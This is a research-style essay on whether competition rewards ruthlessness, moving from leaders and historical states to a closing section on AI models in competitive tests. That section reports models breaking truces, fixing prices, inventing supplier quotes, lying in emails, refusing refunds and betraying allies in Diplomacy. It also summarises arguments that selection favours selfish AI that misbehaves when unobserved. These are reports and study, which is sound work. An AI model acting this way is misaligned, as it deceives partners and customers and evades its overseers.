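A correlation of 0.1 is too small to worry about when choosing a shift manager, but it can matter more for heads of AI companies and heads of state, because the selection for those positions is far narrower. A simplified calculation with invented correlations illustrates how much more.

Suppose that ruthlessness and success in gaining power both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of r between them. Success then consists of r times a person's ruthlessness plus unrelated things such as talent and luck. In the top one in a million for success, people are on average about 4.95 standard deviations above the mean, a standard deviation being the usual measure of how widely people differ. Their average ruthlessness is r times that:

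average ruthlessness of those chosen = 4.95 × r

At r = 0.1, this group's average ruthlessness is half a standard deviation above the population mean, so a typical member is more ruthless than 69% of the population. That difference is noticeable but not extreme. At r = 0.25, roughly what Anderson found for extraversion, a typical member would be more outgoing than 89% of people.

The effect is larger at the extremes. This table shows the chance that a person chosen for success is among the most ruthless 1% of the population.

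| Correlation between ruthlessness and success | Chosen from the top one in ten | Chosen from the top one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| 0.2 | 2.2% | 8.6% |

If the correlation between ruthlessness and gaining power is 0.1, an ordinary manager is 1.5 times as likely as a random person to be among the most ruthless 1%, and a leader selected from a million people is more than three times as likely. Among ten such leaders selected independently, the chance that at least one belongs to that 1% would be about 28%, compared with 10% if ruthlessness made no difference. In a race like the one in Polborn's model, the most reckless competitor sets everyone's pace, so the race would depend on that one person.

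Anderson's null result for managers doesn't settle the matter, because the effect could still be large at the extreme. Treating the first study's margin of error as a range of correlations, from −0.04 to 0.14, puts the chance at one in a million between about 0.6% and 5%.

The calculation also assumes that the same weak correlation holds all the way to the top, where nobody has measured it. If Landay and Harms are right that moderate psychopathy works best, the most ruthless people may drop out long before they get there. They could also be more common at the top than the calculation implies, if ruthlessness helps in the last few steps but hurts in earlier ones. Even at a correlation of 0.2, more than nine in ten of the people chosen would come from outside the most ruthless 1%.

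### Coups, elections and dead dictators

A manager who bullies a colleague will still need her help later, and in the offices Anderson studied, the penalty for being unhelpful offset the gains from intimidation. That penalty may be smaller in a violent contest, because a colonel who shoots his rivals during a coup won't need their help again. It doesn't disappear, because he still needs other officers to trust him beforehand, as earlier rulers needed their supporters.

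Anderson and colleagues asked how harsh, selfish and suspicious each workplace was, and found that disagreeable people did not reliably gain more power in the harsher ones. The estimated effect of a harsher workplace on their advantage was positive in the first study, at 0.07 (margin of error −0.01 to 0.16), and barely positive in the second. This tests only a mild version of the idea that ruthlessness helps more in harsher conditions, because even a harsh office is far less extreme than a civil war.

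Anderson told Medical Xpress (2020) that his findings don't directly cover elections, but that disagreeable politicians might have trouble keeping the allies they need. The political scientist Brian Klaas argues the opposite in *How many politicians are psychopaths?*, though without measuring it. He describes a series of hurdles that discourage people who want to serve but that psychopaths clear easily. Politicians rarely take personality tests for researchers, so studies of elections often rely on ratings by experts or voters, who already know which candidate is ahead.

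Famous tyrants are poor evidence that struggles for power favour ruthless people. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* attributes the "dark tetrad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy and sadism to Hitler, Mao and Stalin, partly because of the personality cults they built. That description may well be right, but they built the cults with power they already had, so the cults don't show what the men were like before they gained it. A biographer who knows about the purges will also interpret Stalin's youth differently from that of a rival who lost. To show that ruthlessness helped the winners, researchers would have to rate the losers of the same struggles from equally good records, and many of the losers were ruthless too.

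The traits measured in all these studies also overlap only partly with ruthlessness. Psychopathy scores include impulsivity, which makes a person easier to catch. Someone who is almost always pleasant, and harms people only when doing so would decide a contest, might score as very agreeable. *What is malevolence?* points out that people high in malevolent traits can be hard to recognise and may hold sincere moral convictions.

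The office studies are probably a fair guide to who gets promoted inside a large AI company. They are less useful for predicting who succeeds as a founder, because founders don't rise through an existing hierarchy. Anderson's first study also excluded people in organisations with fewer than five employees, the size at which many companies start. The studies provide almost no evidence about people willing to seize power by force.

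### Judging a particular leader

The useful evidence about a leader comes from before he had power and shows how he treated people who could do nothing for him. Suppose two founders of an AI company competed for the top job, and letters from that time show that one of them won by lying to the board about the other. That would suggest that competition favoured ruthlessness, especially if the same thing happened at other companies. If the winners were mostly the better engineers or the better talkers, and treated junior staff no worse than the losers did, ruthlessness probably had little to do with why they won.

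If holding power made a leader behave worse, people who had known him for years would describe a change that began around the time others lost the ability to refuse him. If he had behaved just as badly when he ran a team of four, power only gave him more opportunity to do so.

Such a check makes leaders look kinder than they are if their victims keep quiet. Iowa State University notes that people with an abusive boss often find another job instead of reporting him, so a clean record may only mean that his victims left. The check can also make leaders look worse than they are, because nobody collects stories about the rudeness of people who never became famous. Asking the same questions about the person who came second helps with both problems.

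## What the history of states shows about ruthlessness and success

As king of Belgium, Leopold II had to work with an elected parliament. From 1885 he also owned the Congo Free State, where he answered to almost nobody. During his reign Belgian workers gained their first labour laws and most Belgian men gained the vote. In the Congo his agents took hostages, burned villages and mutilated people to make them collect rubber. Since the same man ruled both countries, his personality can't explain the difference.

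It makes little sense to ask whether a state was ruthless without saying towards whom. *Insiders* here are the people a state counts as its own, and *outsiders* are everyone else. States have often gained by treating insiders well, or at least the insiders they needed as workers and soldiers. There is much less evidence that they gained by treating outsiders well, although one leading power treated outsiders well at great expense and stayed in the lead.

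### Where ruthlessness paid

In the thirteenth century, Mongol armies usually spared cities that surrendered and often massacred those that resisted. News of the massacres gave other cities good reason to surrender, which saved the Mongols many sieges. They built the largest land empire in history. They also protected merchants, spared useful craftsmen and tolerated most religions, so terror wasn't their only method.

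The victims of terror can also unite against the state responsible. In 612 BC the Babylonians and Medes joined forces to destroy Nineveh, the capital of the Assyrians, who had boasted of their cruelty on palace walls. The Aztecs sacrificed captives from neighbouring Tlaxcala, and in 1521 thousands of Tlaxcalans helped Hernán Cortés capture the Aztec capital. But both empires had dominated their neighbours for generations before they fell.

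The sociologist Charles Tilly gave the best-known account of how war shaped the states of Europe. By his count, Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. Rulers needed armies to survive. Armies cost money, and collecting it required officials, courts and records, so preparing for war built governments. In a 1985 essay, Tilly compared these rulers to racketeers, who charge people for protection against dangers that the racketeers partly create.

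So many states disappeared that selection could have a large effect, but it favoured states that could raise money and troops, and extortion was only one way to do that. Tilly also stressed that rulers had to bargain with people who had something they needed, and often gave them legal rights or a say in government in return. The Dutch Republic and Britain could borrow cheaply partly because wealthy lenders trusted governments in which people like them had a voice. Both countries also ran slave colonies, where enslaved workers had nothing to bargain with.

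Ruthlessness may also help an elite keep power over its own people. In *Ritual human sacrifice promoted and sustained the evolution of stratified societies* (2016), the psychologist Joseph Watts and colleagues tested the idea that chiefs and priests used human sacrifice in this way. They studied 93 traditional societies in and around the Pacific, which, according to Popular Science's *Human Sacrifice May Have Helped Create Complex Societies*, ranged from tiny egalitarian communities to the kingdom of Hawaii. The Christian Science Monitor's *Did human sacrifice create social stratification?* reports that there was evidence of human sacrifice in 67% of the societies with rigid classes, 37% of those with milder inequality and 25% of the egalitarian ones.

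Those percentages don't show whether sacrifice or class came first, and related societies may have inherited both from a common ancestor. Watts and colleagues therefore placed the societies on a family tree and estimated how sacrifice and class had changed along its branches. Societies with human sacrifice were more likely to develop rigid classes and less likely to become egalitarian again. Watts notes that in Hawaii, someone who had broken a major taboo and could afford a slave could have the slave killed in his place.

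The study measures inequality within societies, so it isn't evidence of whether those that practised sacrifice defeated those that didn't. Scientific American also warns against generalising too much from such research. Rome banned human sacrifice in 97 BC and most later empires did without it, so large states evidently had other ways to maintain social hierarchies. Still, the result is a reminder that harming a society's own members can benefit its rulers even if it does nothing for the society as a whole.

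### How war can favour cooperation

Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, thinks war has made people more cooperative within their own groups. A selfish person may do better than his generous neighbours, but a group of selfish people tends to lose to a group whose members share food and defend one another. If wars are frequent enough and losing groups disappear or adopt the winners' customs, cooperation can spread even though each cooperator gives something up.

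An invented example shows how the two processes can have opposite effects. Countries A and B have 100 people each. In A, 80 people cooperate by paying their taxes and serving in the army when called, while in B only 20 do. Cheats prosper in both countries, so the cooperative share falls by five points in each, to 75% in A and 15% in B. But A wins new land and grows to 200 people, while B stays at 100. A now has 150 cooperators and B has 15, so cooperators make up 55% of the combined population, up from 50%. In the Price equation, with countries as the actors, selection between countries adds ten points and change within them subtracts five.

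In 2013 Turchin and colleagues tested the idea with a simulation of Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BC to AD 1500. Communities fought one another, and the winners spread burdensome customs that hold large societies together. War was most intense near the steppe, where horse-based warfare began. The simulation accounted for about two thirds of the variation in where large states arose. That is a good fit, but it doesn't prove that war spread these customs, because horses and flat land also make it easier to trade with distant places and to govern them.

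Turchin's theory does not imply that groups whose members cooperate will treat outsiders well. Soldiers who would die for one another can also be effective at burning villages, and a country may need internal trust because it plans to attack its neighbours. Cooperation within a group may also come from fear rather than kindness, as when people pay their taxes because they are afraid of the tax collector.

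### Do democracies win more wars?

Democracy is a rough measure of a state's concern for its own people, because elected leaders have a selfish reason not to waste their voters' lives. Reiter and Stam (2002), in *Democracies at War*, report that democracies have won more than three quarters of their wars since 1815. They argue that this is because elected leaders are careful to start only wars they expect to win and soldiers from democracies show more initiative in battle, not because democracies are richer.

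*Democracy and Victory* (Desch, 2002) counted the wars again and reached a much less optimistic conclusion. It excluded wars in which a non-democratic ally supplied most of the strength, one side was more than twice as powerful on most measures, or the outcome mattered far more to one side than to the other. The last column of the table, added for this report, shows the probability that the more democratic side would win at least that many wars if each were decided by a fair coin toss.

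| Wars since 1815 | Won by the more democratic side | Chance with a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| All wars that Desch could classify | 36 of 51 (71%) | 0.2% |
| "Fair fights" only | 12 of 21 (57%) | 33% |
| "Fair fights" involving a clear democracy | 6 of 9 (67%) | 25% |

The more democratic side's apparent advantage mostly disappears in the fair fights, but 21 wars are too few to rule out a real one. If that side had a 71% chance of winning each war, it would still win 12 or fewer of the 21 about 13% of the time. Desch also had to decide which fights were fair, and others would no doubt have chosen differently.

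A second objection is that Reiter and Stam left draws out of their main analysis, even though leaders who choose their wars carefully should avoid long stalemates as well as defeats. In Ball, Reiter and colleagues' *Exchange on Democracy and Victory* (2011), the political scientist Alexander Downes describes adding draws and countries that had joined a war after it started. Democracies still won somewhat more often than other states, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

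Downes (2009), in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*, uses Vietnam as his main counterexample. President Lyndon Johnson's top officials knew that escalation would probably lead to a costly stalemate. He escalated anyway, partly because he feared that withdrawal would cause a backlash and destroy the Great Society, his programme of domestic reforms. If Downes is right, concern for poor Americans was one of Johnson's reasons for sending an army to Vietnam.

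Even if democracies win more wars, this may have little to do with how they treat people. According to Desch, Britain, Israel and the United States make up about 56% of the cases involving the most democratic states and 75% of those states' victories. Each of the three may have won for reasons specific to it. Desch points out that wealth, education and a safe location make a country more likely both to become a democracy and to win its wars. Britain won 81% of its wars after 1648, long before most British people could vote, and 89% of those after 1815. France won 58% and 56% over the same periods. If democracy were the main cause of victory, both records should have improved more.

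The theory that democracies choose their wars well also implies that they often attack weak opponents, which is prudent rather than considerate. Reiter and Stam add that democracies acting in secret behave more like other states and violate their opponents' human rights in ways their own citizens would probably find repugnant. Voters protect themselves fairly well, but they protect foreigners only if they care about them and know what their own government is doing.

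### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

In the early 1800s Britain had more to lose from ending the slave trade than any other country. British ships carried 52% of the slaves taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 anyway and freed the empire's slaves in the 1830s. Britain also spent decades bribing, pressuring and sometimes attacking other countries to make them end the trade too.

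Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), call Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that about 5,000 Britons died, mostly from disease, and that the campaign cost 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. By comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23% of national income in development aid with no commercial conditions between 1975 and 1996.

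Patrols, diplomacy and courts accounted for only 0.05 percentage points of the 1.78% of national income, and compensation for slave owners accounted for 0.09. The largest losses came from business that Britain gave up, including 0.55 points from the slave trade itself and 0.54 points from lower exports to the West Indies. The total is approximate, and the items that Kaufmann and Pape list add up to 1.95%, perhaps because two of them overlap.

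Rivals took over much of what Britain gave up. Britain's share of world sugar production fell to 15% by 1850, while producers that still used slaves more than tripled their output. Until 1850 the Atlantic slave trade continued almost as before, carrying about 525,000 people a decade. Britain's campaign against the trade also strained its relations with France, which resented the searches of its ships. Kaufmann and Pape think this helped push Britain into an alliance with Russia that it would rather have avoided, and indirectly contributed to the Crimean War.

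Yet Britain remained the leading power throughout. Its economy was growing by roughly 2% a year, so if the losses didn't compound, the campaign left it about one year behind where it would have been. In the terms used for AI companies, its cost of concern was about 2%. That is a lot for a country to give up for the sake of foreigners, but far too little to decide a contest in which the leader is well ahead. Equally matched rivals might find even 2% a year hard to accept, especially if they needed the money for weapons.

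Most Britons had disapproved of slavery for decades without doing anything about it. The core of the antislavery movement came from Protestant groups outside the Church of England, whose members believed that God would punish the country for its sins. They were about 6% of adults by the mid-1830s, but elections were so close that both main parties needed their votes. So a small group with strong convictions made a state act against its material interests. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), Gwee and Tan found that principle mattered most in votes on whether to keep the expensive naval patrols.

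The same state treated many other people badly, which shows that a government can have real concern for one group of outsiders and almost none for another. In 1839 it went to war with China to defend British opium traders. About a million people died in Ireland's famine while Ireland exported food. The campaign against the slave trade was itself violent at times. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes how the campaign became a model for "civilisational" intervention elsewhere, and *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* warns against turning it into a legend.

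Britain's campaign against the slave trade shows that a leading power can afford to spend heavily on helping outsiders. It doesn't show that such concern helped Britain become a leading power, because Britain had defeated Napoleon and begun to industrialise before the campaign cost it much. Kaufmann and Pape found no other clear case of a state paying so much for a moral cause abroad. Other states may have held back because they feared falling behind, or because too few of their citizens cared.

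### The American nuclear monopoly

From July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. Some people wanted it to use the advantage while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project to build the bomb, wrote in early 1946 that a truly realistic country would destroy any unfriendly power's ability to make nuclear weapons. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union soon, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening it with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. President Harry Truman neither attacked the Soviet Union nor made that threat.

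One explanation is that an attack on the Soviet Union would have failed. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, and a specialist team needed many hours to assemble each one. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that a planned attack on seventy Soviet cities would kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry, but would not make the country surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have occupied much of Western Europe. The United States had cut its forces from about 12 million people to 1.5 million within two years, and few voters wanted another war.

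Waiting also seemed safer than it was. American intelligence considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, and Groves expected the Soviets to need much longer. Governments have little reason to start a terrible war immediately if they think they have years to decide.

Moral objections probably mattered too, though it is hard to know how much. NSC-68, a US government strategy paper from April 1950, rejected preventive war partly because many Americans would find it repugnant. The same government had burned Tokyo and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki five years earlier, but its willingness to kill civilians in a war already under way doesn't show whether it would have started one.

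If a shortage of bombs had been the only reason for restraint, the United States should have become more willing to attack as its arsenal grew. By 1953 it had more than a thousand nuclear weapons, many times the Soviet number. In a private note that year, President Dwight Eisenhower wondered whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment. In 1954 he told reporters that he wouldn't listen to anyone who seriously proposed such a war. By then, however, Soviet bombs could have destroyed cities in Western Europe, so fear of retaliation and conscience were again both reasons not to attack.

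The nuclear monopoly wasn't a decisive lead, because it never allowed the United States to overrule everyone else. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the Americans moved bombers to Britain but relied on cargo planes to supply the city with coal and flour. The case is therefore weak evidence about what a government would do if it could disarm every rival overnight at little risk to itself. But it does show that a leader may consider a rival's success much less bad than the war needed to prevent it, which corresponds to an enmity well below 1 in the race models.

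### Nazi Germany

In the short run, Nazi Germany supplied a good deal of what its own people consumed by ruthlessly exploiting the people it conquered. By 1943 it was taking at least a third of France's national income. In 1944 more than seven million foreign workers and prisoners of war, most of whom had no choice, made up about a quarter of Germany's workforce. Food and goods from occupied countries helped keep German civilians fed almost until the end of the war.

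Nazi cruelty also wasted people whom Germany needed. German forces let about two million Soviet prisoners die, mostly of hunger, disease and exposure, before the spring of 1942. Soon afterwards, German officials were searching Europe for workers to fill their factories. In parts of Ukraine, people who hated Stalin had welcomed the German army with bread and salt, but the occupiers lost most of that goodwill through shootings, starvation and deportations. A purely selfish conqueror would have treated the Ukrainians better to get their help. Much of the cruelty came from ideology, so Nazi Germany is a poor test of ruthlessness in the strict sense of harming others when that helps one win.

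Persecution at home also hurt Germany. From 1933 the regime dismissed Jewish academics, including several of the world's best physicists, and many of those dismissed went to Britain or the United States. In 1940 two of these refugees, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, worked out in Birmingham that an atomic bomb could be small enough for a plane to carry. Hans Bethe, who had lost his post at Tübingen, later led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos. The people Germany drove out had been insiders until the regime decided otherwise, and many German Jews had fought for the country in the First World War. So it isn't enough to ask how well a state treats its insiders, because the people in charge can change who counts as one.

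Germany's enemies were much stronger than it was, so we can't conclude that it lost because of its cruelty. Desch gives the Allies a lead in Europe of 3.8 to 1 in iron and steel and about 2.5 to 1 in population. The atomic bomb came too late to affect Germany's defeat. The Soviet Union did most of the fighting, facing about 85% of the German army for most of the war. Stalin had let millions of his own citizens starve and had shot many of his best officers, so this wasn't a considerate alliance beating a ruthless one. In 1940, Germany had beaten Western democracies of about equal strength in six weeks.

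### Why history can't settle the question

The number of independent cases is far smaller than the number of wars, because Britain and the United States appear in the data repeatedly and states copy one another's armies, laws and taxes. Ten countries that adopted elections after the same war don't provide ten separate tests of whether elections help. The study of human sacrifice used a family tree to deal with this problem, but no comparable tree exists for the great powers of the twentieth century.

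Some considerate societies may also be missing from the record because others destroyed them. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, had a law against killing. When two Māori groups with guns invaded in 1835, the Moriori met in council and decided to keep the law. The invaders killed several hundred of them and enslaved the rest. We know this because survivors gave evidence in writing and in court. An earlier people who made the same choice might have left only tools. Ruthless states that failed early are missing too, so nobody can tell which way the missing cases bias the record.

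Wealth also complicates the comparison. Rich countries can afford both pensions and well-equipped armies, so the effects of wealth can look like the effects of kindness. To separate the two, historians would have to compare states that were equally rich and secure before the contest but treated people differently. They would also have to agree on what success means, including whether a state that conquers its neighbours but collapses fifty years later has succeeded.

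Most importantly, past rulers needed healthy and willing people. When Britain recruited soldiers for the Boer War around 1900, so many volunteers were unfit that the government set up an inquiry, and a few years later schools began to provide meals for poor children. Fear that weak recruits would endanger the country was reason enough to feed those children, even for someone who didn't care about them. Most of what looks like the success of considerate states may be the success of states that treated people well because they needed them. That fits Dafoe's suggestion that people became better off because states needed them, a need that AI could end.

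Carlsmith gives a similar warning about the victories of liberal democracies. He calls about a hundred years of data "a little underpowered" as a study of which political strategies compete best. There may be much more ruthless ways to organise a state that nobody has tried, or that people tried before they had the technology to make them work. The same caution applies to pessimists, because nobody has tested how well considerate states could compete using AI.

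### Applying the record to a contest over AI

When a government or company is competing to control powerful AI, the most useful question from history is whom it needs, because cruelty towards those people will probably harm its own chances. It would be a good sign if a ruthless competitor had already lost scientists or suppliers to a gentler one, as Germany did. If a competitor has broken promises or seized foreign assets and its partners still sell it whatever it wants, ruthlessness is probably helping it.

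As with individual leaders, how a state treats people who can offer it nothing in return is better evidence of whether it cares about welfare. Britain's long campaign is evidence of such concern, regardless of the religious motives behind it.

Historical comparisons can mislead because there are so many to choose from. People can cite Britain in 1807 to argue for trusting the leading AI power, or the Moriori to argue for racing. Before relying on either case, it helps to check how far ahead the considerate side was and whether its rival needed anything from it. Britain had the strongest navy in the world, while the Moriori faced invaders with guns and could not stop the ships that brought them.

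## What AI models do when they compete

In July 2026, three AI models ran rival vending machines in a simulated year of business. All three bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15. It cut its own price to $2.14 as soon as the others agreed, according to the TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes.

A company that lets such a system set its prices may never have asked it to break promises, and may not find out that it did. If profits rise, the company will probably keep the system anyway. Ruthless methods could then spread even among owners who would refuse to use them personally, making an owner's character a poorer guide to how the company competes.

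### Why selfish systems might spread

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that evolution will shape AI systems much as it shaped animals. Natural selection needs only three conditions, and he expects AI to meet all of them:

- **Variation.** Companies use different systems and give them different goals and limits.
- **Retention.** New versions resemble earlier ones, because developers build on what they have and copy their rivals.
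- **Differential fitness.** Some versions spread further than others, because more people adopt or imitate them.

These conditions don't determine which traits spread, but Hendrycks expects selfish ones to, because a system with weaker limits has more options. Suppose one company tells its system never to break the law, and another tells its system not to get caught breaking it. The second system may rarely break the law, but it will when doing so helps it and nobody is watching. The rest of the time, it does as well as the first. Hendrycks also expects systems to spread further if they seem more useful than they are or are inconvenient to switch off.

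A system counts as "selfish" here if its behaviour helps it spread at others' expense, whatever it intends, so one that puts a worker out of a job usually qualifies. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also includes systems that help people build more intelligent AI that is harder to understand. An accounting program that replaces a bookkeeper harms her, but it hasn't cheated anyone. Selfish systems in this sense could therefore spread even if competition doesn't reward ruthlessness.

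Developers can object that they decide which systems to copy, as shepherds decide which dogs to breed. Sheepdogs also vary, resemble their parents and differ in how many puppies they have. After many generations they still don't eat the sheep, because shepherds didn't breed from dogs that did.

Hendrycks answers that competition limits this choice. A developer who builds a well-behaved system can't stop someone else from building a less scrupulous one, which customers may prefer. Developers also select only for what they can observe. If they reward a model for answers that people judge to be right, they also reward wrong answers that look right. AI systems may later design their own successors, and many generations could pass before people noticed a change. He accepts that unprecedented worldwide coordination could prevent all this.

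Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Engineers could read the rules of IBM's chess program Deep Blue, but nobody fully understands the programs that later taught themselves to play. This shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but not that selfish systems beat unselfish ones, since a self-taught chess program is no greedier than Deep Blue. His point about what developers can observe is more convincing. People who bred pugs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe, though hardly any breeders wanted that.

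### Training models to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when developers reward a model only for beating its competitors. Two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. In each contest, twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, each commented on two competing messages and chose one.

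El and Zou then trained each model to write more like the winners. In one version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. They tested the trained models on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories per task, and used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, to check the output for harmful content. The table shows the results for the version with comments. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement over the untrained model.

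| Task and model | Trained model's win rate | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The models became more misleading in five of these six cases, even though they were instructed to be truthful. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became both more popular and more accurate. El and Zou also found increases in populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour.

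The paper's abstract makes the trade-off between popularity and harm look worse than its table does. The 188.6% increase in disinformation it reports for social media is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. For sales and elections, the abstract pairs a gain in popularity from one model or training method with an increase in harm from another.

Training for success made most of the models more deceptive, but deception probably wasn't the main reason they won more often. Llama's misleading sales pitches increased by 0.3 percentage points, while its win rate rose by 5.9. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, this would explain only about a twentieth of the gain. For Qwen's social media posts, the same assumption would explain less than half of the gain. Unless GPT-4o missed a lot of deception, most of the improvement came from something else.

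One trained model described a watch case as made of silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. A seller who checked for such claims could probably remove them and lose few customers, which supports the developers' objection, at least where checking is easy. In a separate test, real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), so its advantage wasn't limited to simulated customers.

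### Rival vending machines

The San Francisco startup Andon Labs runs a longer and more open-ended contest called Vending-Bench Arena. Usually four models compete. Each starts with $500 and runs a vending machine at the same location as the others for a simulated year. The models can email, trade with and pay one another, and each model's score is its own profit.

According to TechFeed, GPT-5.6 Sol finished the July 2026 round with about $7,400, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi. Opus 5 also invented quotes from competing suppliers and refunded customers only $8.54 over six runs. It recognised that fixing prices could violate American competition law, but later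 proposed price floors.

The model that broke the most truces therefore came a close second, and the one that broke the fewest came last. Broken truces are also an odd measure of ruthlessness when the truce is an agreement to overcharge people. Sol saved its customers a cent a bottle by breaking its agreement, whereas staying loyal to the cartel would have kept the price up. Like a state, a model can treat its partners well and outsiders badly.

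Results from earlier rounds are also mixed. In April, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) takes this account from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He cited Andon Labs but had an obvious interest in the result.

In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that the model joined fewer price cartels than its predecessors but performed worse, both alone and in the Arena. Concern for others seems to have hurt its performance, but it may also have done worse because it was easy to cheat. A post on Backlist notes that Anthropic's own documentation lists weak robustness against adversarial agents among the model's failings, and a model could be honest without having that weakness. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude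 Opus 4.8* (2026) also describes the model as "scared of getting caught", which would explain its good behaviour without any concern for welfare.

Anthropic's Fable 5, released soon afterwards, went back to lying to suppliers. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it was the only model to start price-fixing in a round against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. There is no evidence that Anthropic gave up honesty to regain profits, which would have supported Hendrycks's argument. TechFeed notes that Anthropic had announced Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models, so a developer's own tests can give a different impression of a model than its behaviour in the Arena does.

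### Inside the models' emails

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of the Arena. It examined 2,583 emails that 13 models sent one another in 20 simulated years. An AI judge classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained threats, price-fixing, manipulation or false claims. AI judges from two other companies classed 11.5% and 10.4% as misaligned. The models' instructions were to run a profitable business and didn't mention deception or collusion.

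Much of this may have been carelessness. About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false factual claims, mostly about payments or deliveries that the model said it had made. Li and colleagues had summaries of the models' reasoning for 218 misaligned emails. These confirmed bad intent in only 33 emails, and in none of the 131 false factual claims among them. But for 69 emails that had looked innocent, the reasoning showed that the model knew it was misrepresenting something. The summaries leave out part of the reasoning, so the true numbers could be higher.

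Models that were better at running a business alone were neither more nor less likely to send misaligned emails, and they didn't single out weaker rivals. This doesn't show whether lying raises profits in competition, because the models were ranked by their profits from solo runs. Competition reduced earnings. The 12 models tested both ways earned an average of $1,447 when competing in the Arena and $3,076 alone.

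Bad conduct tended to provoke more bad conduct, which looks like an effect of pressure. If a rival had recently sent a model a misaligned email, the odds that the model's next email to that rival was misaligned were 1.65 times as high. For a model that normally misbehaves in 12% of its emails, that means about 18%. When Li and colleagues compared each model only with itself, the odds were still 1.42 times as high.

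Yet the odds of an email being misaligned fell by about 10% every 30 days, or almost three quarters over the year, whereas the theory of repeated games predicts more betrayal as a known end approaches. Perhaps the models tested one another early and then settled into a routine. Bankruptcies among the worst offenders can't fully explain the decline, because individual models also improved.

The study also bears on Hendrycks's second condition, retention. The average rate of misaligned emails was 15% for Anthropic's models, 12% for Google's and 11% for OpenAI's, but rates varied far more between versions from the same company than between companies. Some models sent very few emails, so their individual rates are uncertain. Still, if honesty changes that much from one version to the next, the success of a ruthless model is weak evidence of how its successor will behave.

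### Prisoner's dilemmas, Diplomacy and generosity

Simpler games allow a cleaner test of when ruthlessness wins. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Most had 24 players, starting with two copies each of two AI models and ten hand-written strategies such as tit for tat. Strategies that scored above average received more copies in the next phase. The tournaments differed mainly in the chance that a match would end after each round. These are the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

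| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini cooperates | GPT cooperates | Gemini copies in the last phase | GPT copies in the last phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 |
| 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 |

Gemini took over only when most matches lasted a single round. The chance of another round was one quarter, and for cooperation to last with these payoffs, it must be at least one half. The GPT model kept cooperating and disappeared by the third phase. Gemini also scored lower after taking over, because its copies then mostly met one another and earned about 1 point per move instead of the 3 that cooperators earn together.

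Gemini adjusted its play to the length of the game, so competitive pressure changed its behaviour, and selection then favoured the change. In longer matches among Gemini, the GPT model and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, all three cooperated more than 92% of the time. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, with models that were small for their time and are now old.

Players have more to gain from betrayal in Diplomacy, a board game that OpenAI's o3 won by betraying its allies in Every's 2025 matches. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) explains that players negotiate in private and nothing binds them to their promises. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) found that models broke 60% to 78% of their promises to support another player or join an attack. They kept promises to defend or stay neutral more often, perhaps because those are easier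 to keep. A broken promise isn't always a lie, since plans change, and the figures don't show that the models that broke the most promises won.

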